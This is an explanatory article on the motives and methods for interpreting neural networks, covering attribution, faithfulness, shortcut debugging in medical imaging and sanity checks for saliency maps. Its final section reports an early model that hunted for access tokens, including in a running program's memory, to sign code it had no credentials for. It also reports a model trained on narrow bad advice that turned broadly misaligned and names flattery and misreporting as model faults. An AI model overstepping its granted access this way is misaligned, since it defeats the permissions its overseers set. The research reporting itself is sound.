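# Why interpret neural networks? Debugging, accountability in medicine and driving, security and legal compliance

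## What does it mean to interpret a neural network, and who asks for it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers fit those values to examples until the function turns inputs, such as chest X-rays or sentences, into useful outputs, such as a diagnosis or the next word. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a network reaches its outputs; many researchers use "explainability" to mean the same thing. Engineers ask for it to find faults, crash investigators to find the cause of a death, security teams to find ways to stop attacks, and rejected loan applicants to find grounds to object.

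### Why the weights do not give the answer

The smallest possible network has one neuron. Suppose an alarm has two sensors, with readings x1 and x2 between 0 and 1. The neuron multiplies each reading by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. With both weights at 1 and the constant at −1, the output is f = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), and the alarm sounds when f is above 0.5. Anyone can see from this formula that neither sensor can set off the alarm alone.

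A neural network arranges many neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations, the values the neurons output, change with every input. AlexNet, an early image classifier, had 62 million adjustable values, and today's language models have billions.

Neural networks are hard to interpret partly because of their size, but also because nobody wrote their weights. A training procedure adjusted them a little at a time to reduce errors. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) counts the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, although it might overwhelm a developer, and programmers wrote that code for purposes they could name. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei admits that his company, the AI developer Anthropic, cannot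 say at a precise level why a model picks one word over another, or why a usually accurate model occasionally makes a mistake.

Looking at single neurons does not help much either, because most respond to unrelated things. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which rarely mean anything on their own.

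OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an attempt to make a language model easier to interpret by forcing most of its weights to zero during training. The researchers then looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do a given task. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. A handful of components did this by recording the opening mark, finding that record later and copying it. This circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they cut the circuit's few connections.

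That is about as complete as an explanation of a network gets, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the technical paper on these models, reports that sparser weights make a model less capable. It also reports that keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. A circuit found on one task may also be a misleading guide to what its components do on other tasks, since the same component can do different jobs on different inputs. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* therefore examines individual weights across all the training data.

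### The main kinds of explanation

Most interpretation methods are post hoc, meaning that they are applied after training to explain a model without changing it. They are not designed to give a full account of the model.

The most common kind of interpretation is attribution, which gives each input feature or pixel a share of the output. An attribution drawn as an image is called a saliency map. The simplest attribution uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that the gradient can be zero even for an input that affects the output. For example, if a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, its gradient at x = 2 is 0, although x is the only reason the output is not 0. The paper's alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline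 that represents the absence of information, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input. The shares then sum to the difference in output between the baseline and the real input.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that needs no access to the model's internals. LIME randomly switches off words or patches of an image, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them, giving more weight to the samples closest to the original input. The fit balances accuracy near that input against simplicity, and the linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

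Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. To apply them, one adds the input features one at a time, notes how much each changes the output when it arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival. For a feature i among n features, the share is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only these shares meet three conditions at once: they add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when its contribution grows. Exact calculation is hopeless for images. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and the number of orders is the factorial of that, so software has to estimate.

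A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who is refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The lender can tell the applicant this without disclosing anything about the model's internal logic. Several such explanations usually exist, and the one with the smallest change may be useless if the applicant cannot make that change.

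Example-based explanations show training examples that the network represents similarly to the input, or those that most influenced the prediction. Concept-based explanations use ideas that people already have, such as a film's genre, and estimate how much each one matters to a class of outputs.

Other researchers study a network's activations directly. Some train a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To show that, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Anthropic amplified a pattern that represented the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. With language models, researchers can also read the chain of thought, the step-by-step text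 a model writes before or with its answer. OpenAI finds it informative for now but calls full reliance on it brittle.

The alternative to interpreting a neural network is to use an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough that people can read its reasoning directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points to a list of three rules, based on age and past crimes, that predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in American courts. But Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that models usually called interpretable, such as a deep decision tree or a linear model with enough features, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

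### One alarm, several explanations

The methods are for answering different questions, as the alarm example shows. When both sensors read 1, the output is 1 and the alarm sounds.

The gradient is 1 for each input, so if either reading drops by 0.01, the output also drops by 0.01. The two gradients sum to 2, twice the output, so they cannot be the inputs' shares of it. They describe sensitivity only at this point, and at (0.4, 0.4) both gradients are 0.

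The Shapley shares use (0, 0) as the baseline, where the output is 0. If sensor 1 is added first, the output stays at 0 because f(1, 0) = 0. Adding sensor 2 then raises the output to 1, so sensor 2 gets all the credit. In the other order, sensor 1 gets all the credit, so each sensor's average share is 0.5. Integrated gradients also give each sensor 0.5, since the output stays flat for the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and rises over the second half.

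That agreement occurs because the case is symmetrical. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x1, x2), which returns the smaller of two inputs. They show that at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give x1 all the credit, while Shapley values split it evenly between the two inputs. They concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

LIME's explanations depend on its settings. If it weights the four on/off combinations of the two sensors equally, the best linear fit has a coefficient of 0.5 for each sensor and a constant of −0.25. When both sensors are on, this fit gives 0.75, but the true output is 1. Lundberg and Lee object to LIME's usual settings because they can cause this kind of mismatch.

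The counterfactual is to lower either reading by 0.5. The output then falls to 0.5, which is no longer above the threshold, so the alarm stays silent. Lowering both readings by 0.25 also works, and is a smaller change in straight-line distance.

The Shapley and counterfactual answers both contain 0.5 by coincidence. If the threshold moves to 0.2, the counterfactual becomes a drop of 0.8, while the Shapley shares stay at 0.5. A technician worried about a drifting sensor needs the gradient, someone dividing credit for the output needs the shares, and someone who wants the noise to stop needs the counterfactual. The actual rule, that both readings have to be high, does not appear in any of these numbers. A reader who sees "0.5 each" could easily suppose that one sensor alone produces half the output, when it produces none.

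### Faithful and merely plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. "The alarm sounded because sensor 1 was high" is plausible but not faithful, because it suggests that the alarm would also sound at (1, 0), where the output is zero.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Better performance by users doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. In another of their examples, a system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random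 punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model without learning anything about how it works.

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can never be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. If an explanation is right nine times in ten, the reader does not know which cases to distrust. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that complete faithfulness is impossible but propose judging faithfulness by degree, so that a method might be faithful enough for one task or one region of inputs. That standard seems more practical, but it answers Rudin's objection only if someone can establish where the explanation holds.

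Several tests check whether an explanation reflects how a model works. Researchers can delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes, although it may change only because the altered input is unlike the training data. They can also scramble the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work in which some methods gave the same explanation after scrambling, and so explained nothing about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

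Predicting a model's outputs is a good test of an explanation, but the test is hard to set up. Rudin describes a model that uses age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. An explanation that refers only to race could predict the model's outputs quite well and still be false. Exposing the error would require a case that breaks the correlation by changing race and holding everything else constant.

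Recent results give no reason to treat one desirable property of a model or its explanations as evidence of another. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tests image models on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but are unrelated to the task. One training method made models more robust when the shortcut changed but made the explanations less faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still considers how to measure faithfulness an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across models and tasks.

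Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model, which is a limitation that matters in medicine and science. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that two equally reliable models can both have faithful explanations while only one of them matches the structure of the real phenomenon.

### Where the list of reasons came from

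People wanted explanations from software before modern neural networks existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules in fields such as medicine. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) recounts that explanations of these systems served two purposes, testing the system and winning users' trust. The software could print a trace of its reasoning, but developers found the traces hard to interpret and users mostly could not follow them. A neural network has no hand-written rules to print in such a trace.

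When Lipton reviewed the newer literature in 2016, he found the motives "diverse and occasionally discordant". Researchers wanted trust, hints about causes in the world, assurance that a model would hold up in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. Lipton criticised trust most, arguing that if it means confidence that a model is accurate, a good accuracy score provides it and interpretation adds nothing. The motives can also conflict. A transparent model might win over doctors now but lead to worse health care later if it predicts less well. Lipton argued that the motives all reflect a gap between the score that training optimises and what people care about in use. An employer, for example, wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but only productivity is easy to express as a number.

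Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, which one can quantify. An estimate of a missile's position, for example, may be uncertain even when the problem is fully stated. But nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or every form of discrimination a lender should avoid. Similarly, a clinical system designed only to lower cholesterol doesn't account for whether patients will keep to the treatment. They see no need for explanation where mistakes have no serious consequences, or where long study and real use have validated a system. Their examples include postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

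This criterion fits debugging and safety better than it fits accountability. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation has to answer for a decision and bear its consequences. A thoroughly specified and tested system can still hurt someone, and that person will still ask why. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, list accountability as a separate motive and suggest it may be the core one.

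The survey by Zhang and colleagues sorts the reasons for interpreting neural networks into three groups: high reliability, ethical and legal requirements, and scientific use. Reliability covers both ordinary faults and deliberate attacks. According to the survey, interpretability can make failures easier to detect and help engineers find the cause, but it does not make a model more reliable.

All of these arguments rest on cases, and it takes experiments to find out whether explanations deliver the promised benefits. Doshi-Velez and Kim rank the possible evidence by how close it comes to real use. The most direct studies test real users on their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Cheaper studies give lay people simplified tasks, and the cheapest involve no people and measure a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of features in an explanation.

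### Who asks, about what, and when

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that nobody should call a system interpretable without adding for whom. They define six roles, which look like this when a lender uses a model to judge applications:

| Role | In a loan decision | What they want to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | The lender's developers, or an outside supplier | How to improve accuracy, safety or bias |
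| Operators | Staff who deal with customers | Whether they gave the system the right data, and what to pass on |
| Executors | Senior staff who set the lending rules | Whether decisions based on the output are good ones |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | Why the lender refused, and how to challenge or change the result |
| Data-subjects | Earlier applicants whose records trained the model | How their data affect decisions about other people |
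| Examiners | Regulators or an ombudsman | Whether the system complies, and what happened in a past case |

One person can hold several roles, and the interests of different roles can conflict. An explanation that helps a loan applicant improve a score may also help the applicant game it, which gives the lender a reason to disclose less.

*Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) gives a similar list for a self-driving car, which includes the engineer who builds the object detector, the carmaker, the buyer, pedestrians the cameras record, and insurers who must price the risk. The carmaker, unlike the pedestrian, wants to know how far a malfunction is due to the network and how far to the rest of the system. Neither list has a separate category for security teams. The closest example to an attacker is a military one from Tomsett and colleagues, in which the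 target of an operation wants to know how to escape detection.

People's roles are at best a rough guide to what they need. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that lists of roles conflate what people know with what they need. An auditor may want the same detail as a developer without having a developer's training. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini studied industry practitioners and found that needs also change as a project moves from conception to building to deployment.

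The kind of explanation people need depends on when they ask for it. Before release, developers and safety testers look for general patterns in a model's behaviour and can spend days on them. A doctor at the bedside needs the reasons for one prediction quickly. An investigator who later reviews a decision needs the reasons that applied when it was made. Tomsett and colleagues point out that this requires either stored explanations or a system that can still respond exactly as it did then, which may be very resource-intensive if the model has kept learning. The person affected by the decision usually asks last. According to Wachter and colleagues, that person may want to understand the decision, contest it, or find out what to change before trying again. How far the law supports any of these aims is disputed.

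In practice, engineers have benefited most. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a 2020 survey which found that organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting and did not show them to users.

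## Can explanations reveal errors that test scores hide?

Engineers usually judge a network by its score on held-out data, examples they set aside before training. A network that has only memorised its training examples will score poorly on this data. The score rarely reveals that a network relies on a shortcut, because engineers normally split one dataset at random, so a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training examples also does so in the test examples.

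Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, created this fault on purpose. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of their dog pictures and 20% of their cat pictures, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. With equal numbers of each animal, answering "dog" whenever there is a watermark and "cat" otherwise is right 80% of the time. The networks' score was the probability that the model gives a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture, so guessing would score 50%. On held-out pictures with the same watermark pattern, these networks scored 92%, while networks trained without watermarks scored 85%. When half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, the networks trained with watermarks scored 79% and the others scored 87%, so an engineer with only the first test set would have chosen the worse networks.

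Models can also learn shortcuts that nobody planted. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two text classifiers to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One learned from the original posts, in which headers and authors' names revealed the topic, and the other from posts with many of these clues removed. The first classifier scored higher than the second on held-out posts (94.0% versus 88.6%) but lower on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% versus 69.0%).

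### From an odd explanation to a repaired model

Explanations can help here, but only as part of a longer procedure:

1. Notice something odd in an explanation, such as a highlighted corner of a photograph.
2. Form a hypothesis about the cue the model relies on.
3. Confirm it by editing the cue in or out of the input, or by testing on data where the cue no longer predicts the answer.
4. Repair the data or the model.
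5. Test again on data without the shortcut.

The best-known example is a horse detector. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other an older model based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of an image's details. Both recognised horses well. The researchers explained their outputs with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output backwards, layer by layer, among the values that produced it, until each pixel has a share.

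The resulting heatmap highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the older model it highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older model's "horse" output but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

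In this case the explanation led researchers to a fault they had not known about, although the fault was not in the neural network. They named such behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

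Thousands of heatmaps are too many to inspect one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar ones automatically and inspected the groups. The older model's horse heatmaps fell into four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The same technique exposed a fault in the neural network, which recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed the fault when they checked heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network relied on it.

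In the equally famous husky and wolf study, Ribeiro and colleagues created the fault themselves, although the study is often cited as a similar discovery. They chose 20 training pictures so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed the classifier's predictions for ten pictures to 27 graduate students who had some training in machine learning. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME explanations of the same ten predictions, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

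This is good evidence that an explanation can communicate a fault, but weaker evidence that it can help people find one, because the two mistakes already pointed to snow and no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. The newsgroup experiment is more persuasive evidence that explanations can help people repair a classifier. Crowd workers without machine learning expertise read explanations of the worse classifier and marked words that seemed irrelevant to religion. After three rounds, they had removed about 200 words, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. The work took under 11 minutes per chain of participants.

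### The medical cases

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from some hospitals and tested them on X-rays from others, where the networks often did worse. Networks could also identify the source hospital almost perfectly. Since pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's X-rays than in another's, recognising the hospital was a useful shortcut for predicting the disease. The test at other hospitals revealed the problem, and heatmaps illustrated it by highlighting the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray.

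Explanations contributed more in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021). Early in the pandemic, researchers often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on such data did far worse on X-rays from elsewhere, which showed that something was wrong. Heatmaps then suggested that the networks were relying on cues such as text markers and the edges of the image, which the team could investigate by altering the X-rays.

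In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) recreated this situation with a network that already had a fault before anyone trained it to detect COVID-19. Unsupervised learning means training without labels for the final task. It often produces a general-purpose network that other developers build on, so one fault can spread to many products. The team trained a small COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a network trained to match medical images with their captions. All 272 X-rays of infected patients in the training set came from one online collection, while 2,552 of the 2,720 others came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

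The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It made no mistakes on NIH pictures, but it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 uninfected patients (40%) from the online collection. Including the 45 NIH pictures lowered the overall false alarm rate to an unremarkable 14%. To find the cause, the researchers used a version of LRP that shows which parts of two images make a network treat them as similar. For pairs of infected patients, those parts were written annotations on the X-rays. Splitting the score by source had already exposed the fault, but unlike the explanation, it required a record of where each picture came from.

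Their factory example covers every debugging step. A simple model detected defective products by comparing each photograph with pictures of defect-free ones. The explanations showed that it also responded to fine pixel-level noise in the background. The researchers therefore switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths such noise away. The share of defects the model missed then rose from 4% to 26%, and F1, a score that combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Adding a blur at the model's input removed its dependence on fine detail and raised F1 to 0.93 with the new pictures.

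Kauffmann and colleagues call their work the first to show that such effects are widespread in unsupervised learning. For defect detectors, though, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found that every model it tested used faulty reasoning in some cases.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a fault that a test at another hospital would probably not expose. In the 1990s, researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was among the most accurate. But a rule-learning program trained on the same records produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The records were correct. Doctors had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which made them more likely to survive than other patients.

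The prediction was therefore accurate for patients who received the usual treatment, but using it to withhold that treatment would have been dangerous. Other hospitals also treat such patients urgently, so their data would probably contain the same pattern. Doctors recognised the problem because they could read the rule and knew how hospitals treat asthma. Caruana and colleagues later found the pattern again with an inherently interpretable model that shows each feature's effect as a separate curve that doctors can inspect and correct. The researchers inferred that the neural network might have learned the same pattern, along with others they could not see, but nobody found it by explaining the network.

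### Do heatmaps depend on the model?

These cases are successes that researchers chose to publish, so they don't show how often a heatmap misleads. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that any heatmap method should pass before engineers use it for debugging. The first scrambles the network's weights layer by layer, starting at the output. The second trains a network on shuffled labels, so that it memorises its training pictures but can only guess on new ones. A method passes if its heatmaps change in both tests.

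Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation failed. It produces sharper pictures by discarding negative values as it works back through the network, but its output looked much like that of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using a model. Integrated gradients gave mixed results. After much of the network had become random, the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely, but the outline of a bird was still visible. An engineer could easily have mistaken that outline for a meaningful explanation.

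The result drew two serious replies. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that it depended on the choice of pictures. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, trained and untrained networks may both respond to the digit, so similar heatmaps prove nothing. They made pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. With a trained network, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered. With an untrained network, the two methods highlighted both objects, so guided backpropagation, which had failed the earlier test, passed this one.

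Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the scoring. Several of them had also worked on the horse study, which used a method that does poorly on these checks. One common measure of similarity between two heatmaps A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Two maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero. The factor then shrinks towards C / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C), which is small, so the noise counts as having changed and passes the test. Binder and colleagues also pointed out that randomising the last layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the earlier layers do not respond to a patch of grass, a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank both before and after.

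These replies are convincing as objections to using scores to rank methods, but neither is a defence of a method that ignores the model. Yona and Greenfeld explicitly accept that such a method is useless for debugging. An engineer can reasonably use the checks to reject a method if the pictures and the measure are suitable, but passing the checks is weak evidence for a method.

Clark and colleagues then tested the inference behind the horse case. They applied five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP with the horse study's settings, to the same pictures with and without a watermark. The watermark's area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, even in networks that had never seen a watermark in training. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the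 area's importance. Whether the watermark had been a useful or an irrelevant cue in training explained only 2% to 3%.

Reversing the colour code, so that dark pixels had high values instead of low ones, left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged. But with two of the methods, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. The heatmaps mostly reflected how much the watermark stood out in the pixel values.

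The result is limited because Clark and colleagues tested one common type of network with the methods' default settings and ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the answer. That choice can matter, since Binder and colleagues cite work in which integrated gradients failed a randomisation check when this distinction was ignored but passed when it was kept. Visual prominence also can't fully explain the original horse discovery, because the heatmaps of two models for the same picture differed and only one highlighted the tag. The cutting and pasting is still good evidence too, because it doesn't rely on heatmaps. A highlighted tag is a reason to cut the tag out and see whether the model's answer changes, but the highlight alone no longer shows that the model relies on the tag.

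Even when a network really uses a cue, that is not necessarily a fault. For example, a network may use a watermark to subtract the mark's effect from the picture of the animal underneath. Networks trained with watermarks on half the pictures of each animal did about equally well on all of Clark and colleagues' test sets, so they needed no repair.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Unlike the researchers in most of these experiments, an engineer with a new model does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted several kinds of bug and checked which ones attributions could expose (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020). When they placed every bird in the training set against the sky and every dog in front of bamboo, the heatmaps correctly highlighted the backgrounds. When they instead gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label, the heatmaps for those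 pictures looked much the same as with the right labels, so they were little help in finding the errors.

The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. They firmly rejected models with wrong labels or randomised weights, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. For the model that relied on backgrounds, most noticed that the heatmap did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. The predictions helped participants least with this model, and it was the only one where the heatmaps had something to add, but many participants were unsure how to interpret the heatmaps.

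The 2022 follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues), addresses the engineer's problem more directly. The planted shortcuts included a hospital tag on hand X-rays, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Attributions highlighted the tag in pictures that contained it, but they often did so even for models that did not rely on it, and they were poor at showing the blur. They gave no clear warning of the tag shortcut on pictures without the tag, which may be all an unsuspecting engineer looks at.

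A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, included a group that saw only predictions. The researchers told some participants about possible shortcuts and not others. The table gives the median willingness to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
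|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led uninformed participants to reject the faulty model. Only concept scores led informed participants to reject it, and a user must first name the concept to test for. That conclusion is fair, but the explanations had some use. Uninformed participants who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the faulty model a 3 and the sound one a 4, whereas those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. An explanation that moves people from approval to indecision could still be valuable if it prompts another test.

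Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple images, then trained a separate classifier to identify the faulty ones from their explanations. On models it had not seen, the classifier was right 71% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It did better than chance even when the explanations were for images without the shortcut. But it learned from dozens of models with the same known fault, so an engineer looking for an unknown fault would not have the examples needed to train one.

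Some of the more encouraging evidence comes from agents, programs that learn by trial and error to play a game or control a machine. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment with a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw game scenes altered in ways that would have changed the agent's action. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people looking for an agent's faults did better, and revised their hypotheses more readily, when they could request clips of particular behaviour than when they watched a fixed selection of highlights. This fits the debugging procedure, in which the first odd observation is often misleading and each question depends on the previous answer.

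Critics of explanation methods tend to make an exception for debugging. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that post hoc explanations are the wrong basis for users' trust, yet call explanation tools useful for finding faults. The user studies only partly support this exception, and few of their participants were engineers working on their own models. The studies also mostly measured whether people noticed a fault, but debugging requires fixing it too.

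Rachum and colleagues propose to measure the repair instead. Their planned benchmark starts with deliberately broken agents, such as a data-centre cooling controller whose temperature sensor reads 5 °C too high. An AI coding agent tries to fix each one using an explanation method, and the score is how well the repaired controller performs. In a comparison run, the coding agent has the same code and tools but no explanation method, so a method counts as useful only if it improves on ordinary debugging. The researchers have no results yet and acknowledge that what helps a coding agent may not help a person.

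## Does looking inside help find faults in large language models?

The horse detector relied on the wrong cue for one label, a tag in the picture, and researchers confirmed this by cutting the tag out. Large language models write free text and, as agents, also run commands and edit files. Their worst faults are often tendencies, such as flattering users, misreporting their work or pursuing a goal that somebody planted in training. Such a tendency may appear in one conversation in a thousand, and an engineer who sees it once still doesn't know when it will appear again.

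Anthropic describes such a case in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the report on capabilities and safety published with the model. An early version of the model had to fix a bug and submit a signed code change, but it had no credentials for signing. It reported this, and the user replied that the model had managed before. The model then searched the file system for access tokens and later tried to extract some from a running program's memory. The researchers could see what the model did from the log of commands, but they examined its activations to learn why it kept going.

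### From activations to features

Superposition makes it hard to find faults by examining single neurons. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes the usual working assumption that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. Two neurons could then represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the two activations are (−1, 1.74), the first neuron's value fits either the second or the third concept, but the pair is exactly twice the second direction.

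A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that searches for such directions. As *BLOCK-EM* (2026) defines it, an encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list of numbers z, none of them negative, and a decoder uses that list to rebuild the activations:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b.

Each d is a direction, each z is the strength of that direction in the current activations, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the activations accurately with as few nonzero z values as possible. Researchers call the resulting components features. In the two-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would output z = (0, 2, 0).

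The autoencoder learns features without labels, so researchers label each one afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most. A label is only a guess about what the feature does. To test it, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting one, while the model generates text. They then grade the output.

To build a probe for a concept such as deception, a researcher collects examples with and without it, then fits weights w and a constant c to the model's internal activations h so that w·h + c is high when deception is present. This takes little compute and is often accurate, but someone must first think to look for deception. Sparse autoencoders are attractive because they might reveal a fault nobody had named.

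### Tracing a known fault to its cause

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's best-known attempt to find faults by looking inside a model. Other researchers had discovered that training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave badly in general. The OpenAI team reproduced this by training GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of incorrect advice in a single field. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

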